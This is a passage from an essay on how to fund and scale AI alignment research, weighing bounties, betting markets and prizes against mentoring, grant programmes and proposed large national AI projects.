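An experienced MATS mentor was pessimistic about bounties, replying that checking solutions takes a lot of time and that it is hard to state a question precisely enough for a bounty while still capturing something important. He expected an hour spent mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties. If he is right, bounties would make the shortage of experienced people worse. The proposer suggested a betting market instead. A funder would bet that no paper on a question would reach a certain number of citations, and a researcher who had written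 a good one would bet against the funder. This would save experts' time, but the researcher would have to wait perhaps a year to be paid, and well-connected authors attract citations more easily.

Bounties also pay only after the work is done. One would-be researcher said he could accept a salary of £40,000 with a good chance of a £20,000 bonus, but could not work unpaid for nine months in the hope of £60,000. Someone would still have to decide whom to support during the work, and bounties were meant to avoid that kind of grantmaking.

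Prizes have worked well where success was easy to judge. In the 1990s a foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft that could carry three people into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million on the attempt, and the judges only had to check whether a craft had made the flights. The closest alignment problems are those that can be scored automatically, like the ten failures in Anthropic's study. But AI agents can already search cheaply for answers to those problems, so a bounty might mostly pay people to run agents.

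### Government programmes and a national project

The simplest option for governments is to repeat the Alignment Project every year with more money. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so it could perhaps have funded up to 41 more without seeking new applicants. Reviewing the proposals took experts' time, but far less than supervising the work would have. The obstacle seems to be commitment more than cost, since Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was more than four times the £27 million that governments, companies and charities pooled for the project.

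Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a much larger American programme, modelled on Apollo and aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today. They prefer Apollo because it was civilian and open. They think a secret military project would make the public distrust AI and could provoke a dangerous race with China.

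Safety and security research is one of the programme's seven aims, alongside others such as energy, data and spreading the use of AI through the economy. Alignment research also could not absorb much of the money. Spread over 1,000 researchers, $100 billion a year would be $100 million each. Most of it would have to go on computers, power stations and people who do other work. Suddenly spending even a tenth of it on alignment would push up researchers' pay long before it produced many more researchers.

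The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal is cheaper, at several billion dollars, and focuses more on safety. It would compel the leading AI companies to work together on alignment and give outside scientists access to large models. Cooperation might let the companies' safety researchers share work they now do separately, which would help before anyone new was hired. But the project would also train models more powerful than companies could afford to build, including ones that might be dangerous, to study how they fail. The Foundation accepts that this could produce the kind of system it fears, but argues that it would be better to find out in a secure government laboratory. Training such models is much riskier than hiring researchers too quickly, and a government could fund the shared research without doing it.
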